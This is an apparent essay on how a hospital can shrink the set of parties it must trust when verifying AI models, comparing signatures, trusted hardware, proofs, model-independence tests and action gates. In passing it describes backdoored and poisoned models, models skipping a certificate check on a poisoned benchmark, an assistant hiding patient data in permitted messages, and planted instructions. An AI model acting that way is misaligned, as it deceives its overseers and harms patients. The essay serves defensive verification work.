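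These are worst-case results, and Moser and colleagues say that the first is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can decide about other programs. The results imply that L can't have a perfect gate, though its gate may still be good. They don't apply to a gate that uses human judgment, but that doesn't show that a person would judge any better.

### Where the theory applies to trained models

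L chooses L₂ by training it and looking at the test results, not by proof, so nothing forces L₂ to reason in a weaker theory than L₁. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic, and that an agent's proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than its statistical estimates because they rest on assumed probabilities. This is a good reason not to read the Löbian obstacle as a prediction about language models. Moser and colleagues' example of the drifting score is closer to what labs do, since it applies to any loop that accepts updates based on a limited test.

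The obstacle would matter more if systems began to redesign their own reasoning and had to justify the change by proof. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about research on tiling agents, thought the research was relevant to AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but was more excited about research that assumes part of the learning algorithm stays fixed, because the resulting system might be easier to analyse.

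The same idea works for software. Suppose L requires a machine-checkable proof with each program that its models write for the pipeline, and one small checker verifies all the proofs. L₁ then never has to show that everything L₂ might prove is true, because the checker examines each proof separately. But the checker becomes a root of trust, so L must not let anything in the loop replace it. Proofs also cover only properties that someone can state formally. "This function never reads the signing key" may qualify, but nobody knows how to formally state "this model gives sound medical advice".

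### A second model as a checker

For everything else, L can use a model from another lab, K, as the counterpart of Wheeler's second compiler, asking it to review the script that L₁ wrote and to grade the data again.

The comparison is much weaker with models. Wheeler could compare two files bit for bit, but two models asked for the same script will write different ones, and both may be fine. L can only compare the models' assessments. If K's model finds a flaw that L₁ missed, L can investigate. If neither finds a flaw, how much L learns depends on how likely they are to miss the same flaws.

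Models from different companies can acquire the same fault from the same source. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 both learned to skip the certificate check when SICA ran them on the poisoned benchmark. A committee that ran on a different company's model and had no stake in the benchmark score might have objected, but Roesner and Kohno didn't test this.

Shared ancestry makes common faults more likely, and there are several ways for it to arise:

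- The two models may come from the same base. F's assistant and G's translation model both do, so neither is much use for checking the other for a backdoor in L's base.
- They may share training data. V may sell judgements to both L and K, as Mercor did to several labs, and both may have read the same 250 planted documents on the web.
- One may have learned from the other's answers, which can pass on hidden traits through subliminal learning.

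Labs often don't publish where their data came from, so L may not know how closely K's model is related to its own.

### Testing whether two models are related

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test for shared ancestry by comparing models' weights. The order of the hidden units in each layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Fine-tuning barely disturbs this order, so unit 57 in F's model still resembles unit 57 in L's. If the models started from separate random weights, unit 57 in one resembles unit 57 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit.

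Their basic test works as follows:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
2. Shuffle the units of the first model at random and measure again. Repeat this many times.
3. Count how often a shuffled copy is at least as similar to the second model as the original was. If this almost never happens, the models are related.

With 99 shuffles, the strongest possible result is a probability of 1 in 100 that unrelated models would look this similar. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the matches line up in order. It needs no repeated shuffles and can give far stronger evidence. These probabilities are exact if the first model's training treated all units alike, as the usual methods do. A developer who tests its own model against someone else's can therefore rely on a positive result without trusting the other party.

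Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models (210 pairs) with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. They linked Llemma to Llama 2 even though it had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

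Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. A second test therefore matches up the units before comparing the models. It also works when the architectures differ, and can show which parts two models share. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had made the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give exact probabilities, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were consistent with exact ones. It detected every related pair that Zhu and colleagues tried, including some in which they had retrained whole layers from scratch.

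The test's main limitation for H is that Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers. The tablet model in the example pipeline started from K's small model and learned to imitate F's merged model. The test would correctly classify the tablet model as independent of the merged model, although it learned its medicine from that model. A positive result is therefore good evidence that a model is unsuitable as a checker, but a negative result rules out only shared starting weights. The test also needs both models' weights, which outsiders don't have if the makers keep them private.

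*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives a developer tests that don't need the other model's weights. They check whether that model was trained independently of the developer's own, and whether a given text was written independently of the developer's model. L could use the second kind to look for its own model's writing in a dataset that K trained on. But the tests require L's training data, which developers are often reluctant to disclose, so an outside auditor could rarely run them. They also require either a large amount of the other model's text or the retraining of a collection of models.

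## Where the smallest trusted base lies

Every mechanism that lets H check one party requires H to trust others instead. To see how small H's trusted base can get, we start with no checks on the three claims from the example pipeline and add one mechanism at a time. The lists below omit H's own computer, the hash function and the signature scheme, because H needs those for any check.

### "C serves the weights F released"

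With no checks, H has only C's word, so its trusted base contains C's staff and software and every place the adapter passed through after F released it, such as a model hub.

If C verifies F's signature before it loads the file, the trusted base no longer includes the hub, but it now includes F's signing key and L, which certified that key. It still includes C, because C runs the check and H only receives the result.

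If C runs the assistant inside a TEE with the digests of the weights pinned, most of C leaves the trusted base too. The chip maker, the verifier, the authors of the serving program and whoever published that program's digest must now be trusted. C's maintenance staff must still be trusted because they can reach the hardware, and devices costing under $1,000 have defeated current TEEs.

A zero-knowledge proof attached to each answer would remove C's staff, the chip maker and the serving program from the trusted base. H would then rely on F's key, L's certificate, the proof system's assumptions and the program that checks the proofs. H would still need F's key because the claim is about F. Without it, H could learn that C serves one particular file, but not that the file is F's.

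H could also download the base model and the adapter, verify both signatures and run the assistant itself. This removes C from the trusted base with no new mechanism, but H has to buy GPUs and trust its own IT department instead of C.

### "F trained the adapter on dataset D from L's base by recipe R"

At first, H has only F's word, so the trusted base contains F's engineers, its training server and software, and every place from which F fetched L's base and D.

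Signed records of each step remove from the trusted base anyone who could have swapped files between steps. But F holds all the signing keys, so the records give H no independent party to trust.

Attested training removes F's engineers from the trusted base only if F can't open the machine. If the machine is in F's office, the people with physical access to it are the ones H wants to check. A cloud host would therefore have to keep the machine, and the trusted base would then include the host's staff, the chip maker and whoever wrote the training script.

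A replay system such as Liu and Sharma's replaces trust in F's account of the steps with trust in the people who wrote the recording program. The GPU drivers remain in the trusted base, and cheating confined to a few steps would probably go undetected.

A proof of every step removes F from the trusted base, along with its hardware and software. L's key stays because the claim mentions L's base, and whoever tells H which digest belongs to D also stays. The trusted base gains whoever translates R into the equations that the proof covers. If they leave out a step, F can skip it and the proof will still verify.

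A simpler alternative, as with serving, is for an auditor to repeat the run, which would take minutes for an adapter like F's. F would have to make its training deterministic and give the auditor D. H would then rely on the auditor and on the software and GPU type that both runs shared.

### "The assistant has no hidden trigger"

This claim starts with by far the longest list: V and its experts, L, F, C, everyone who wrote the web text in L's training data, whoever or whatever wrote D, and all the software that handled any of these.

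Signatures, attestation and proofs can remove from the trusted base the people who might have altered a file or lied about a step, but not the people who wrote the data or whoever chose the recipe and the random starting values. H would also need the premise that harmless data gives a harmless model, which isn't about any party and sometimes fails. Strictly speaking, then, no list of honest parties, however long, is a support for this claim.

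If a scanner could find every trigger, H would rely on the scanner and whoever ran it. V, L and F would drop out of the trusted base, because it would no longer matter who had made the model. No existing scanner comes close, so a clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't remove anyone from the trusted base. Suppose H put the chance of a backdoor at 2% and used a scanner that misses 5 of 41 backdoored models, as Microsoft's did in tests. A clean result would lower the chance to about 0.25%, assuming the attacker hadn't already tested the backdoor against the same scanner.

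### What each mechanism swaps

The table covers mechanisms that somebody has built and measured.

| Mechanism | Leaves the base | Enters the base | Cost | Largest or most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature with a public log | hubs, mirrors, storage providers | the signer's account and login provider, the certification authority, the log operator | 32 minutes to hash and sign 2,276 GB | Llama-3.1-405B, by Meiklejohn and colleagues |
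| Signed record of each step | anyone who swaps files between steps | the layout's author, each step's signer | under 0.6 seconds to check a package | Datadog's software releases, by Torres-Arias and colleagues |
| Rebuilding a converted file | whoever converted it | whoever supplied the compiler and settings | one more conversion | 7 of 8 target files matched, by Liu and Tsai |
| Attested serving | the host's administrators and hypervisor | the chip maker, the verifier, the serving code's authors, the publisher of its digest | 2.2 times the price of an ordinary processor, about 48 times that of a GPU | compressed Llama-3.1-8B, by Schnabl and colleagues |
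| Attested training | the trainer's administrators | the chip maker, the training script's authors | under 8% more time | fine-tuning of BERT and a reranker, by Spoczynski and colleagues |
| Replaying a sample of steps | the trainer's word, except about rare false steps | the recording program's authors | up to 19% more time | 2 billion parameters, by Liu and Sharma |
| Proof of each answer | the host and its hardware | the checking program's authors, the proof system's assumptions | 53 tokens a second on one GPU, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | 31 billion parameters, by Attestable, as listed by Xia and colleagues |
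| Proof of each training step | the trainer and its hardware | the checking program's authors, the specification's author | about 1,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step | adapters for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, by Liao and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues |
| Proof of a test score | the developer's word on the score | the authors of the questions and the checking program | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters, by Liang and colleagues |

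Most of the low-overhead methods in the table add a new company or signer to the trusted base, whereas proofs require trust only in a published program that anyone can review.

### Rooting trust in a chip

Most people who have tried to shrink a trusted base in AI were considering a harder case than a hospital. They ask how two rival states could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement when neither trusts the other and both want to keep their models secret. People working on this problem disagree about where to put the root of trust.

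*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) puts the smallest trusted base in hardware. In the proposed design, flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign a statement such as "this training run used fewer than X operations" without revealing the exact number. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the signing key. It could also blow microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again.

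The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. The chip's owner alone could set those rules, or a group of states could set them by unanimous agreement. To keep the rules current, the device could stop working unless its owner installed an update every few months.

So the trusted base for a flexHEG claim includes the guarantee processor's designer and manufacturer, the enclosure, and anyone who may sign updates. Petrie and colleagues want a fully open-source design and a supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction, which are demanding requirements. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a chip's designer normally has the authority to sign its firmware updates. They add that inspectors would have to confirm both that the chip matches its published design and that the design has no backdoor.

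Most firms that design chips no longer make them, so they must also trust the factory that does. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) warns that software updates can't necessarily correct, or even fully detect, a flaw the manufacturer has planted in the silicon. Researchers have built such flaws by changing only the doping of the transistors, which adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged.

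*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. On-chip metering of computation, the category that includes flexHEG, still requires research. A single guarantee processor is easier to protect than many small circuits spread across the chip, but it is a single point of failure. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment.

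Ansari would accept tamper-evident hardware instead of tamper-proof hardware, on the model of international nuclear inspections. This seems more realistic, but it adds inspectors to the trusted base, because someone has to check the hardware for signs of tampering.

### Rooting trust in a proof

Xia and colleagues favour cryptographic proofs because anyone can check them without trusting a chip vendor. They object to running a job with several providers because one party can't check the result alone, and to replaying saved stages of training because that gives only statistical assurance.

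The computation that proofs require matters less if an inspector checks only a random sample. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of catching a developer who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. One of the provers in Xia and colleagues' survey takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take one GPU 28 days, or 28 GPUs one day, which a government could easily afford.

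A larger model would take longer. The proof would also have to reproduce the GPU's rounding to match the recorded output bit for bit, and the working paper lists that as an open problem. The paper therefore keeps proofs as a fallback.

### Rooting trust in several small devices

The working paper's preferred design assumes that rival states will never trust the same chip. It says that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. Any chip that the relying party's own country didn't make stays untrusted in this design, even after inspection. The state that owns the data centre and the state that inspects it therefore each bring their own devices:

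1. Network taps sit on the cables that link the AI machines to the outside world. They hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting state.
2. A glass splitter copies that outgoing signal to the owner, who recomputes the hashes to make sure the taps sent nothing else.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The owner must then supply the original data to an isolated set of computers inside the same data centre.
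4. These computers form at least three clusters. The owner trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each has different hardware, software and suppliers.
5. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and looks for forbidden uses. A result leaves the room only if all the clusters agree.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Each cluster therefore has a minimal trusted device that gives the fast chips the inputs but withholds the output the owner reported, so a compromised chip can't simply copy it. The device itself then compares that output with the rerun's. As a precedent, the working paper cites TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a small trusted device, written in only 3,543 lines of hardware code, rechecks a processor's work.

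Withholding the answer does not help if the owner's machines and the fast chips share a planted fault, because both would give the same wrong output. According to the working paper, the scheme depends on the clusters not sharing weaknesses. That may be hard to arrange because so few companies make fast AI chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design of the taps and describes it as placing "the root of trust in physics", because the only parts that both sides must trust are optical ones with no logic in them. A splitter is two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The taps do not capture anything that travels by another route, so both states also depend on guards, cameras and shielding.

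Nobody has built the whole system. The working paper is a draft and is open to corrections. It predicts that governments and companies will accept the scheme only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

H could borrow the idea on a small scale by sending made-up patient questions to C and to a second host that also has the weights, then comparing the answers. According to the working paper, a computation can be repeated exactly if the host records the chip model, the software versions, how it split the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. C can't tell a made-up question from a real one, so it would risk detection if it served different weights, unless the second host made the same substitution.

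### Rooting trust in people

Baker and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, propose six largely independent layers of verification, which is almost the opposite of minimising the trusted base. Each layer could verify an agreement by itself if fully built. One uses security features in the AI chips, and two use separate devices that monitor network traffic or quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

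If each of the six layers independently had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. In practice, whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same employees, so a state with a small and loyal team could defeat both. For this reason, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these two would work. The great advantage of both methods is that they need no new technology.

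Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long verification mechanisms would take to design and put in place. A "high" feasibility rating means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means some innovation is needed, probably within reach of fewer than 200 experts working for a year.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time |
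|---|---|---|
| informants, whistleblowers and interviews | High | under 1 year |
| inspectors who read the developer's code | Medium | 1–2 years |
| signed audit trail linking the tested model to the deployed one | Medium | 1–3 years |
| safety tests inside TEEs | Medium | 1–4 years |
| rerunning parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| better science of model evaluation | Medium | 1–5 years |
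| flexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years |
| a data centre that all parties trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates, and they assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Two years later, tools for signed audit trails exist, but Ansari's 2026 review still found no working prototype of on-chip metering. Scher and Thiergart's more useful finding may be that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. A hospital can apply that too, by paying an auditor to visit F and watch the training run.

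### A gate that leaves the model out

Some claims don't require anyone to trust the model. For example, "The assistant never changes a prescription without a doctor's approval" is about changes to H's records system. If every change has to pass through a small program that enforces the rule, the claim holds even if the assistant has a backdoor.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program of this kind for AI agents on a personal computer. Agents send PunkGo requests to observe, create, change or execute something. It blocks a request unless the agent's permissions cover both the action and its target, and it can hold risky actions until a person approves them. It records each action in a Merkle tree, the structure Sigstore's log also uses. In tests, it took under 1.3 milliseconds to handle a typical action and processed about 400 actions a second.

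Zhang assumes that the program, the hardware and the hash function work correctly, and treats the language model and its tools as untrusted. For the prescription claim, H would add whoever wrote the permissions and the doctors who approve the changes. V, L, F and C would drop out of the trusted base. Checking the training, however thoroughly, cannot reduce the trusted base as much.

PunkGo isn't yet strong enough for this. Zhang calls it a "verified" kernel but lists machine-checked verification as future work. Anyone with full administrative rights on the machine can stop the program, edit the stored record and rebuild the tree. Its protection also depends on the agent having no other way to reach the records system. A doctor who approves two hundred changes a day may stop reading them.

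A gate also controls only where an action goes, not whether its content is right. If a doctor asks the assistant for a dose and it replies "40 mg" when the right answer is 4 mg, the gate checks only that the assistant may write to that doctor's screen, so the wrong dose gets through. The assistant could also hide patient data in the wording of a message it is allowed to send. Cankaya and colleagues' device rewrites the headers and timing of network traffic to remove hidden signals, but they leave messages hidden in the content to other rules. The guarantee processor has the same limitation. Petrie and colleagues say it could detect that a model was searching software for vulnerabilities, but not whether the user meant to repair or exploit them.

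### What "smallest" could mean

H's options are easy to rank when the list of parties H must trust under one contains the list for another. If H itself checks C's attestation report instead of hiring a verification company, it drops one party and adds none. Attested serving and proofs of each answer can't be ranked this way, because attested serving requires trust in the chip maker, while proofs require trust in the checking program's developers. Neither list contains the other, so neither counts as smaller.

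Counting entries isn't enough to compare trusted bases, because the count depends on how finely H divides them. "The chip maker" can be one entry or three, if H lists the designer, the factory and whoever signs the firmware separately. A base with fewer entries also isn't always more reliable. One component that works 90% of the time is less reliable than three that each work 99% of the time, since all three work at once about 97% of the time if their failures are independent.

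The smallest trusted base also depends on which party is relying on it. In the working paper's design, each state's base includes its own devices but not its rival's. H can reasonably treat its own IT department as a root of trust, but when L lets H run the model on H's servers, L wants protection from that department.

As with the signature and the phone call, it is more useful to ask how an attacker could most easily make the claim false while every check still passes. If H requires both attestation and a proof to accept that C serves F's weights, an attacker who finds a bug in the checking program must also defeat the TEE.

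An attacker who steals F's signing key still defeats both checks, because both supports contain it, so H should address that key next. F could require two keys, held by different people. The weakest point might then be how L decides whose key to certify. H can stop when the cheapest attack costs more than an attacker could hope to gain. H has to guess both figures, but rough guesses are enough to show that F's single key matters more than a second proof system.

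### What no mechanism removes

Someone always has to write down what the checks compare against. In attestation this is whoever publishes the expected digests, and in a proof it is whoever turned the recipe into equations. A mathematician can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what H wanted. Baker and colleagues say the same of treaties. Inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a limit on a test of dangerous abilities, but showing that the limit addresses the danger would take a separate analysis. H can write its own specification, and is well placed to do so for dosage advice, but then it has to trust its own judgement of what matters.

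Someone also has to judge the data. V's experts decide which medical answer is better, and Chiesa and colleagues showed that in general no proof can replace their signatures. H can ask a second group of experts to judge a sample again, but this helps only to the extent that the two groups make different mistakes. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks may make the same ones.

The last judgement is about a model's behaviour. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats checking whether a model is on an approved list as mechanical, and deciding whether to approve it as a judgement call. Scher and Thiergart describe current evaluations as somewhat insufficient for measuring what advanced models can do and very insufficient for predicting what they tend to do. An AI inspector could protect the owner's secrets by reading confidential files and returning only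 "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". H would then rely on the inspector, which would have to withstand instructions planted in those files.

People also have to decide what a failed check means. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. The working paper warns that an agreement would soon collapse if states treated every mismatch as a violation, while a state that accepted every excuse would deter nobody. H has the same problem when an attestation check fails and staff must decide whether to keep the assistant running. An attacker who can't forge a check may be able to trigger so many false alarms that H's staff turn the check off.

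Better inspection can still catch problems later, provided the records cannot be changed. In the working paper's design, the owner keeps the original data and the inspecting state can challenge old hashes at any time, so a cheat has to fool future screening software as well as this year's. H could likewise require F to keep D, unchanged and matching the signed digest, for as long as the assistant is in use. Better scanners or more careful readers could then examine exactly the data F says it trained on.
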